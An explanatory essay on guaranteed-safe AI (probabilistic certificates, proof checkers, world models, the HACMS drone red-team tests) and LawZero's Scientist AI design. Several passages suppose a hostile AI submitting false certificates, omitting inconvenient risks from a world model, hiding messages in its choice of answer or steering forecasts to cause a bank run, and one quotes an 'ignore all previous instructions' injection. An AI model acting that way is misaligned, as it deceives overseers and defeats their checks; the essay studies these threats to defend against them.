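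The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1, can't borrow, and plays games that are fair at best. The chance of ever reaching £1,000 is at most one in a thousand, whatever the betting strategy. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, call this the most basic form of such a certificate and build on it to handle more complicated specifications.

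A made-up grid shows what V might look like. Its state is the number of units of spare generating capacity, and a blackout occurs when none are left. Each hour the grid gains a unit with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3. V is 1 at zero units and halves with each extra unit. At five units V is 1/32. An hour later it is 1/64 with probability 2/3 or 1/16 with probability 1/3, so its average is still 1/32. The average also stays the same at every other level. A grid that starts with ten spare units has a V of 1/1,024, so the chance that it ever blacks out is just under one in a thousand.

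This grid can build up spare capacity without limit, which no real grid can do. Suppose it can hold at most 20 units. When the reserve is full, it can shrink but not grow, so V rises slightly on average and the third condition fails. No other function would work, because if the grid runs forever, bad luck will eventually last long enough to empty the reserve. The chance of a blackout at some point is therefore 100%.

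*Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that a function that never rises on average may not exist. The usual remedy, which *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) also uses, is to allow a small average rise at each step and bound the risk only over a limited period. The bound is the function's starting value plus the total rise permitted over all the steps. If the made-up grid starts with all 20 units, the bound stays below 0.001 for about 3,100 hours, a little over four months. With 30 units, it stays below 0.001 for more than 360 years.

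A realistic guarantee will usually expire, and a small change in the physical system can greatly shorten or extend the time it lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making use of this by deploying a system for a fixed period. If it hadn't passed verification again by the end, it would shut down or move to a safe mode. A shorter period also gives the verifier less to prove.

The certificate gives an upper limit on the risk, so the actual risk may be lower. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that certificates are used mainly because they avoid the exhaustive calculation that an exact figure would need. In an example from Abate and colleagues, a random process has about a 67% chance of reaching its target, but one simple certificate establishes only that the chance is at least 62%. An error in this direction is safe, but a regulator who insists on certificates will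 sometimes reject a controller that is safe enough.

In theory, there is always a perfect certificate, the function that gives the true probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from each state. (For the grid with a limited reserve, that function is 1 everywhere, so it is correct but useless.) A good certificate is hard to find for a system with thousands of interacting parts. Ammann proposes training a neural network to serve as the function. Writing the function by hand would be hopeless for a neural controller on a real grid, but training one may be feasible, and checking a candidate takes far less work than finding it.

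### Why the AI that finds the certificate need not be trusted

Anyone can check the four conditions without knowing where V came from. If the conditions hold, so does the bound, whether V came from a mathematician, a random guess or a hostile AI. An AI that wanted to get a dangerous controller deployed could submit a false certificate, but the checker would reject it. The AI could also pretend that it had found no certificate, but then nobody would deploy the controller.

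The checker can be very simple. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, mention one for general mathematics that has only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People have to understand those 300 lines but not the proof, which might run to millions of lines. Trying out V in a few states isn't enough to check a grid certificate, since the third condition must hold in every state. But the AI can also supply the argument that it does, and the checker only has to follow it.

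Dalrymple and colleagues would also limit the proof-finding AI's knowledge. It could be trained only on mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover, which would leave it with little information about the outside world and few ways to affect it. This precaution is useful, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

People still have to trust the checker, the computer it runs on, the world model and the specification. They also need to know that the proof applies to the system they deploy, which Ammann lists as an open problem when certificates pass between organisations. As AI makes proofs easier to find, she expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit with particular care. A hostile AI that couldn't fake a proof could still offer a controller that met the specification but did harm in a way it didn't mention.

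For the same reason, the AI that helps write the world model needs tighter limits than the AI that searches for proofs. If it leaves out an inconvenient possibility, every later proof will be valid but misleading, and no checker will catch the omission. Dalrymple's plan would keep these assistants at roughly human level, while allowing the proof searcher and the controller to be far more capable than people. That seems like the right place for the restriction, since human reviewers have the best chance of catching mistakes that humans could make. It is much less clear how well they could review a model of something as complicated as an economy.

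### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored the 2024 framework paper, but their own 2023 proposal is more radical. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because their inner workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the useful knowledge and algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as proof-carrying code, which is ordinary software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The AI could write this software directly or use interpretability tools to extract the algorithm from a trained network. Interpretability is optional in the 2024 framework, but one of the two main methods in the 2023 proposal depends on it.

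Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the rewritten software to perform any worse. They think neural networks are better at learning, but that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. This is plausible for some skills and doubtful for others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research directions that includes this one, notes that a physicist can usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one by which they recognise their own mother. If AI systems are similar, verified code would cover only part of what the original network could do. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI may need to reach human level before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which might be too late, so they propose having a separate AI examine the network.

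The other large difference is hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues mostly describe how to show that one system is safe, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want a world in which unsafe systems can't run. Chips would run only programs that carried a proof of compliance. Drones, DNA synthesisers and laboratories would have secure hardware that checked each action against formal rules, and further rules would govern how people could change them. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them.

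They call this the only path to controllable AI, and base part of their argument on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. They reason that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may well find it. At most, this shows that a proof exists for a safe system. The proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof might still be safe. The argument also applies to a formal description of the system, so it depends on the world model, like the rest of this approach.

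Even partial success could help with a halt, though. Tegmark and Omohundro note that control over AI chips could slow the development of frontier systems, and Dalrymple and colleagues list chips with provable location limits, time limits and remote off-switches among the easier early goals. These chips need only short specifications and hardly any model of the outside world. A government could use them to enforce a halt long before anyone had a guarantee for a general-purpose AI.

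## Whether proofs can cover the physical world and people

Unlike a chip with a location limit, an AI that runs a power grid or advises a minister can be proven safe only with an accurate world model, a specification that captures the harm people care about, and a proof that remains feasible at realistic size. Critics mostly accept that people can prove things about programs, but doubt that those proofs can cover the programs' effects on the physical world and people.

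Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs work on symbols and rules, so a proof about a physical system covers only a simplified and uncertain picture of it. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the landing computer's software had no internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, which a defective transistor could still have wrecked. Nora Ammann, who directs the ARIA programme, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that the guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can leave out a great deal and still be reliable, provided that everything in it is true.

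Who is right depends on the task. The rest of this section considers four examples, from easy to hard: a cryptographic protocol, a grid controller, a drug trial and an AI that advises a government.

### A protocol, and software that attackers could not break

Suppose the specification for a drone is that it never acts on a command without its operator's secret key. The world model consists of a stream of messages and an attacker who can read, alter or invent them but can't guess the key. Both the specification and the world model leave little room for disagreement.

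DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried guarantees of this kind on real aircraft in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that at the start, a "red team" of professional hackers had six weeks with the vehicles and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to a quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and fly it themselves.

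The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA (2025). They proved that the new software never misuses memory (a flaw behind many attacks), discards any message without valid credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in.

In the next phase, the researchers gave the hackers full control of one part of the onboard computer, which ran ordinary Linux and a camera application. A microkernel (the core of an operating system) called seL4 separated this part from the rest, and its designers had proved that it keeps other programs apart. The hackers destroyed the camera application but could not get out of its compartment or disturb the flight.

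*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a similar attack in February 2017 on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry people. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick compromised some subsystems in mid-flight, but the helicopter flew on safely. DARPA reports that two test pilots were aboard during the attack and that nobody has hacked the system since. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the researchers behind seL4, announced that hackers at the DEF CON conference had also failed to break into the quadcopter.

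All this took a lot of work. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and the proof that it behaves as specified has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues report that the team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, eleven proving it correct and nine more improving the tools. The project to secure the quadcopter and the helicopter cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld.

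The red-team results are strong evidence for proofs about software, because the attackers knew the whole design and still failed. The attackers were human, though, and AI has since become much better at finding weaknesses. The tests also excluded radio jamming and physical tampering, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. The seL4 proofs also don't cover timing channels, which let an attacker learn secrets from how long an operation takes. Much of the rewritten code came with a guarantee that it wouldn't crash, which is weaker than a proof that it does the right thing.

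HACMS came closest to a physical guarantee with its geofence, a verified monitor that overrides other software to keep the helicopter inside a set zone. In the final demonstration, neither malicious software loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware already inside a camera could make the helicopter leave the zone. The geofence needed only a narrow specification, since "inside the zone" is much easier to define than "safe", and nobody proved that the helicopter would stay clear of a hill.

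Errors can also survive a proof if they are in its assumptions. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, and it comes with a proof that the translation preserves the source code's meaning. John Regehr's team later tested many compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no wrong translations in the part that the proof did cover.

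### A grid controller and the event nobody modelled

Ammann considers electrical grids a good fit for guaranteed-safe AI because engineers understand them well. Suppose a certificate like the one for the made-up grid bounds the chance of a blackout at 0.001. But the world model leaves out one kind of event, perhaps a faulty software update that disables many generators at once, and this event has a 1% chance of happening in the same period. The proof doesn't apply if it happens, so the cautious assumption is that it causes a blackout. The best assurance anyone can then give is

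0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099,

or about 0.011, which is eleven times the risk on the certificate. A proof a thousand times stronger, with a bound of one in a million, would reduce the total only to about 0.010. Halving the chance of the omitted event would reduce it to about 0.006. Once the proof is reasonably good, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the model.

In practice, nobody would know the 1% figure. If the engineers had thought of the event, they would have put it in the model. They could estimate how often models of this kind miss something important, but that estimate would come from experience and judgement, which the proof was supposed to improve on.

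Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee should take account of uncertainty about the model, and give a simple formula for doing so. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each step is an hour and ε is one in 10,000. The assurance is 99.8% for a day, 93% for a month and only 42% for a year. (These are minimum figures, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.)

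The assurance would stay at 99.9% for a year only if ε were below about one in nine million per hour. The self-driving car needed about three million miles without an intervention to establish a failure rate of one in a million miles. By the same reasoning, establishing this ε from records alone would take about 3,000 years of grid operation without a modelling error. Engineers could pool records from many grids, or argue from physics that most errors are impossible. But for rare events, showing that the model is good enough is difficult for the same reason that testing was inadequate.

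Ammann's main answer is to make the model conservative. It needn't predict a component's exact temperature if it can correctly show that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This also answers Dickson's objection that a proof would need complete data about the system's starting state, because a range of possible starting states is enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, doubts that such models can be both correct and useful. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the claim that they are feasible "risible". He worries that a model conservative enough to be correct will give bounds too loose to rule anything out.

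The made-up grid shows how both could be right. Each hour it lost a unit of spare capacity with probability 1/3 and otherwise gained one, and ten spare units kept the risk of a blackout just under 0.001. If engineers aren't sure of the 1/3 and allow for anything up to 0.4, the bound for ten units rises to (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. The grid then needs 18 units to get back below 0.001, and the extra eight may well be worth adding. But if the engineers have to allow for a probability of 0.5, the bound is 1 however large the reserve, so the proof gives no assurance against a blackout.

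So the dispute is largely about how much people know in each field. Ammann's own example, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation, doesn't settle it. The engineers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and Google DeepMind reported that the robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, but none against advanced players. This shows that a crude model can be good enough to act on. But a guarantee would need a proven limit on the model's errors, and Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved one for this model.

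Her other answer is run-time monitoring, which switches the grid to a backup controller when readings depart from the model. If the monitor catches the omitted event in time and the backup prevents a blackout in nine cases out of ten, the total risk falls from about 0.011 to about 0.002, a far larger reduction than the thousandfold better proof achieved. Monitoring also addresses Dickson's complaint that any guarantees will hold only for short periods, because the verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead that the backup could still take over.

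Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if one really believed in the guarantee. This seems wrong for a conditional guarantee, because the monitor checks whether the condition holds. His criticism is stronger when applied to how people describe the approach, since someone who hears "guaranteed safe" probably won't expect that most of the protection might come from an alarm and a backup.

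### A drug trial

ARIA also hopes to use AI with quantitative guarantees in clinical trial design. A trial is partly a mathematical object, so some of its properties can be proved. Suppose an AI designs a trial that drops treatments or recruits more patients as results come in. A verifier could prove that the design has less than a 2.5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective, provided the staff assign patients at random and record the outcomes correctly. The staff might do neither, but auditors can check both assumptions.

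A proof about the trial's design can't show that the drug is safe. Suppose the drug has a fatal side effect in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it during the trial. There is about a 74% chance that none of them suffers the side effect, in which case the trial data contain no evidence of it. If a million people then take the drug, it will kill about 100 of them. Proving in advance that the drug is harmless would require a model of the human body that is correct about every relevant mechanism, including those that biologists haven't discovered.

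In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says he would make artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds illegal, just as it is already illegal to sell drugs without them. But drug companies get their bounds from trials, not from a mathematical model of the patient. The comparison supports requiring developers to provide numbers, and perhaps a lot of evidence, but it doesn't show that a proof could replace the evidence.

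Dickson doubts that anyone will build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make something dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in our own bodies does.

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed this. Under their proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it makes nothing else. Engineers could plausibly build such a machine. But the board would decide what was safe by ordinary scientific judgement, and if it approved a harmful sequence, the machine would make it. Hatfield-Dodds's more general complaint, that world models only move the problem elsewhere, is correct here. Moving the problem is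 still useful, because an AI that can defeat a machine's security but can't influence the board would gain nothing.

Ammann suggests a more ambitious method. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and prove that no pair would let the virus in. This avoids simulating a whole body and errs towards caution, rejecting even some useful gene therapies. It would take a lot of chemistry that she concedes is beyond present abilities. Even with that chemistry, the specification would cover only infection of human cells, so a virus that destroyed crops could pass.

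Dalrymple and colleagues have a broader reply to people who say the world is too complex to model. The scenarios that worry them most involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if sufficiently accurate models were possible. The argument has some force, but a verifier has to cover everything the system might do, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose one that depends on the few things it understands well. An AI without accurate models can also cause a disaster it didn't predict.

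They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is true and probably the best general argument for the approach, but it supports using world models to organise safety work much more than it supports a promise of very low risk.

### An AI that advises a government

If a finance ministry asks an AI how to handle a banking crisis, the effects of the AI's advice depend on how ministers, depositors and other governments respond to it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

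Their alternative is to list the things each person might do, without probabilities, and require the specification to hold for all of them. This works for a pedestrian near a self-driving car, who can move only so fast, but it doesn't work well for a minister advised by an AI. If the list includes everything the minister could do, some response to almost any advice would cause a catastrophe, and the verifier would reject every answer. If the list includes only sensible responses, the guarantee depends on a prediction that the minister will be sensible, which an AI skilled at persuasion might itself make false.

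A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology. Her post partly answers this in a passage about hidden messages. The verifier would require a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and declining to answer, so it could convey at most one bit of information of its own choosing. If 1,024 answers were equally acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits.

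For a mathematical question or a well-defined scheduling problem, that might be a good defence against manipulation. But a memo on a banking crisis can be correctly worded in many ways, and the wording is much of what makes advice persuasive. The ministry could restrict the AI to questions with unique answers, but then officials would have to do most of the advising themselves.

Writing the specification is at least as hard as building the world model. "Harm" has disputed borderline cases, and however a government rescues a bank, some people will end up poorer. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of an opaque network. An AI could try to learn people's values from their behaviour, but most kinds of data fit many different sets of values, and more data of the same kind doesn't always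 narrow them down.

ARIA's revised plan includes research on how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. That might lead to a legitimate decision about which harms to count, but nobody could verify that the decision is correct the way a proof checker verifies a proof, because people who know all the facts can still disagree about how to weigh a pensioner's savings against a young worker's job.

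Government policy also has no backup controller. A grid can return to a safe state within minutes, but a government can't take back a policy after depositors have reacted to it, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the advice was bad.

Ammann largely concedes this case. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also limits it to systems that are too dangerous to use directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles on their own. In a comment, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates, when asked whether the approach is feasible, say it suits closed, well-understood domains, yet argue for its importance by citing the dangers of advanced AI in general.

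That complaint matters a great deal for the case for a halt. Premise 2 is that a different design could give enough assurance for AI much more capable than today's. The proponents defend in detail only a way to get some valuable work out of such AI in fields where people can write good models. Ammann replies that many narrow systems could add up to something fairly general, and that verified infrastructure would leave a hostile AI less to attack. Both points seem plausible, but a government that wanted a trustworthy general adviser at the end of the halt would not get one from this research.

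### What AI-written proofs change

Proving properties of software of realistic size used to be one of the main obstacles. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues wrote that the strongest methods could handle around 100,000 lines of code, and cited an estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in the field. AI has changed this quickly. Ammann reports that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems written for proof checkers, rose from 26% to 63% in about a year.

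On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on November 25 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

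The first version was about 35 times as long as the seL4 proof, and the second less than a sixth as long, though lines in different proof languages aren't strictly comparable. The length of a proof, or a shortage of people who can write one, now seems unlikely to be what stops guaranteed-safe AI. The result also confirms the idea behind the untrusted proof-finder, because people could accept the theorem without trusting Claude or reading 17 million lines.

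Results for software are less dramatic but suggest the same thing. In his talk, Tegmark gives what he calls a toy example, a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted what it had learned into ordinary code, and a formal proof then showed that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. ARIA's plan cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. The test is evidence that AI can write software, not that it can prove software correct. But if AI can also do most of the proving, a project like seL4 might save most of its eleven person-years.

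However, the Riemann hypothesis was an unusually convenient target because mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what it claims, and proving it requires no world model. For a grid, people have to decide which failures to include and what counts as harm before the AI can start looking for a proof. In the example with the omitted software update, even if a perfect proof-finder reduced the 0.001 to zero, the total risk would still be 0.01.

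Ammann accepts this division, so she expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions. For less well-understood sciences, such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, ARIA's plan suggests checking models for consistency rather than correctness, so an epidemic model could pass the check and still be wrong about how the disease spreads.

AI can help with the models and specifications too. Dickson expected it to help much only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann compares the task to programming, where AI assistants were already useful, and wants similar assistants to draft models, find gaps in them and suggest surprising cases for experts to consider. As of late 2026, Ammann's view looks stronger, at least for drafting. An AI given the records of every major blackout might well have suggested the faulty software update.

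A drafted model still has to be checked. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but no comparable program can confirm that a list of possible disasters is complete. Ammann also proposes that AI infer the specification of an old program from its code and tests. This would save a lot of time, but if the old program did something harmful that its tests never caught, the inferred specification might require its replacement to do the same.

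The plan is meant to make trusting AI unnecessary, but it also depends to some extent on AI. Ammann says that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Human experts would have to catch whatever an unreliable modelling assistant left out, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't speed up that work.

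## How Scientist AI is meant to work

Scientist AI is meant to have no aims of its own that could bias its answers, so that people could trust it to help draft world models and to answer questions that no formal model covers. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build it.

### What "non-agentic" means

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, describes three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and to favour behaviour that leads to them. Intelligence is skill at learning, remembering and reasoning. Each pillar is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.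 LawZero wants Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, with limited affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

By this definition a chess engine has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to match its probabilities to the data has no goal, but it acquires a preference if its developers give one class double weight. The standard is strict enough to exclude a tumour detector trained to count a missed tumour as twice as bad as a false alarm, though few people would consider that detector dangerous. Designers of Scientist AI who want caution therefore can't train it into the Predictor, the core that estimates probabilities, and have to put it into the code that acts on the estimates.

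A system is called an oracle because people use it by asking it questions, and it can still have goals. Much of the earlier research on oracles was about how to contain a superintelligence that already had goals. Bengio wants an oracle with no agent hidden inside. Aguirre's category of Tool AI is broader, since it covers any AI that people can keep under control. His restrictions would allow a chess engine, even though it is goal-directed, because it is narrow.

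Removing a chatbot's tools takes away affordances but leaves any goals in place, so the chatbot still differs from Scientist AI, even though both only return answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces sycophancy to the way developers train assistants to please, because this training makes the effects of an answer influence which answer the model gives. A chatbot without tools can also still affect the world by persuading its user, and reconnecting its tools makes it an agent again.

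Fornasiere and colleagues don't consider a language model goal-directed if it has only learned the statistics of human text. But people are agents, so a model that only predicts what they would say next can still act like an agent when its prompt or scaffold gives it a goal.

### From the 2025 proposal to the 2026 design

Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). According to the summary in LawZero's *Research*, they argued that leading companies' focus on general-purpose agents creates risks ranging from misuse to permanent loss of human control. Scientist AI, their alternative, separates understanding the world from acting in it.

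In his talk, Bengio divides understanding into two parts: forming hypotheses about how the world works, and turning them into answers to questions. The system can keep several hypotheses at once. If two fit the data equally well, and one gives an event an 80% chance while the other gives it 20%, the system answers with the average, 50%. A human scientist might then run an experiment to decide between the hypotheses, but Scientist AI would have no drive to do so.

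*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a more detailed design and proves a theorem about its safety. The design's three stages prepare the data, make predictions and decide what to release.

### Separating claims from facts

People write to persuade, entertain and bargain, and some of what they write is false. A model trained to continue their text learns these habits along with the facts. LawZero's remedy is to rewrite the sources before training, which it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven statements appear as plain facts. Everything else becomes a record of what a particular source said at a particular time and place. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote that it does.

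Bengio gives the example of a job applicant who tells an interviewer "I agree with you", but who may only be saying so to get the job. The rewritten record contains only the fact that the applicant said it, and the Predictor estimates whether they meant it.

If someone filled the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on that text would become more likely to repeat the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that, after contextualization, the same text would mainly teach a model about the people who make the claim. Instructions in a prompt would also have much less influence, because the Predictor would receive "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words. LawZero thinks this would probably weaken common tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards, but says this needs more study.

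Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. The boundary between facts and claims also seems unsettled. They treat published scientific theories as claims, yet they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero does the same with the statement that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. These examples are harmless because both statements are true, but someone has to decide when a well-supported theory becomes a fact, and the Predictor will treat any statement classed as fact as settled.

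All of the Predictor's training data must be in this form, so it can't start out as an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could predict as well as a standard model given the same data and computing power. A Predictor as capable as a frontier model would therefore presumably need an equally large training run.

### The Predictor and its target

The Predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability one reaches by starting from initial beliefs (the prior) and updating them on all the data using the rules of probability.

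Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the prior puts the chance at 30%. The manufacturer announces that it works. It would do so with a probability of 90% if the drug worked and 60% if it didn't, so the announcement is weak evidence:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

Then an independent laboratory reports the same result. The probability of that report is 80% if the drug works and 10% if it doesn't, so the chance that the drug works rises to about 84%. The Predictor would use the two documents as evidence about the drug, whereas a language model trained on them would learn how manufacturers and laboratories write.

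The target is the posterior P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n), where y is the statement, x is the context of the question, P_0 is the prior and D_n is the dataset of n records. The prior should be broad and favour causal theories with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, because that would mean weighing every theory that words, mathematics or code can express, so LawZero would train a neural network, Q, to approximate it. The training score J must be zero when Q matches the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues state this as a requirement and leave the efficient approximation of the posterior to future work.

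In the Scientist AI proposal, a Predictor counts as honest if its answers, even wrong ones, depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and not on the effects those answers might have.

They also prove that unjustified confidence, such as giving a statement more than a 95% chance when the posterior is below 90%, becomes rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people typically ask, and whether it does is most of what one would want to know. Rare questions could still get overconfident answers, and questions about unprecedented dangers may well be rare.

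### The Explainer

For harder questions, the Predictor uses a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes hidden causes that might bear on the answer. Suppose the question is whether a patient will improve on the drug. The Explainer proposes the statement "the drug works", and the Predictor gives it an 84% chance. The Predictor also estimates that the patient has a 70% chance of improving if the drug works and a 20% chance otherwise. The combined answer is 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the Predictor's direct answer had been 75%, its probabilities would be inconsistent, which training penalises.

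When a source asserts something, the Explainer must include the truth of that assertion among the hidden causes. The Predictor therefore learns to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, as well as who would be likely to make it. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become central to the Explainer's theories, because a single fact can explain many people's reports, whereas a theory containing only the reports would have to account for each one separately.

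The Explainer doesn't have to be neutral and may propose misleading arguments, because the Predictor assigns each step a probability. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in which a trustworthy verifier checks the work of an untrusted prover, much as in guaranteed-safe AI. The comparison is limited because people can read all 300 lines of a simple proof checker, while the Predictor is a large neural network, and whether to trust it is the main question.

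Ordinary frontier models already have some of the consistency that LawZero wants. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them short sets of records, such as a log of inspections on a faulty machine. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of an outcome, of each hidden cause, and of the outcome given each cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate of the outcome's probability differed from the one calculated from the other answers by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions.

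Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so such a check could flag unreliable answers even when nobody knows the truth. But reasoning through hidden causes didn't always help. When Gemini's two answers differed widely, the combined one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error. None of these models had Scientist AI's training, so an Explainer might do better. The results also show that consistency is weak evidence that a model has no goals, since developers trained these models as assistants.

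### Training without regard to consequences

Accuracy can become a dangerous goal if the forecaster influences what it forecasts. Suppose an AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Depositors ignore any forecast below 50%, which leaves the chance at 20%, but a higher forecast starts a panic that raises it to 99%. Forecasts of 20% and 99% would therefore both be correct. But if developers later reward the AI for accuracy, 99% does better, because its average squared error is about 0.01, against 0.16 for 20%. Training could then unintentionally teach the AI to cause bank runs.

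Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent this. The dataset is complete before training starts, and nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as saving several versions and keeping whichever did best after release. Developers may add later events to a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. Companies routinely choose between products by how they perform with customers, so LawZero would also need the discipline as an organisation not to do the same.

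The Predictor can still learn about the consequences of its forecasts. During training, it answers hypothetical questions, such as how likely a bank run is if the published forecast is 20%, and how likely it is if the forecast is 99%. If both forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the right answers are 20% and 99%, and the Predictor gains nothing by favouring either. The scaffold then chooses which forecast to publish using an explicit rule that auditors can read, such as preferring the less harmful one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

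Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, using every rearrangement of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, such as reversing the results of future coin tosses. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart identically. They prove that these rearrangements do not affect the Bayesian posterior.

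Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves left or right along a line, partly by chance and partly in response to forecasts. If left and right are mirror images, a Predictor that is unaffected by swapping them can't steer the marker to +10, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. But it could hold the marker at zero, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, which they don't analyse. That could be a serious limitation in the real world, since it isn't obvious what the mirror image of "the AI stays switched on" would be.

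### What the scaffold releases

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If the difference reaches a threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer.

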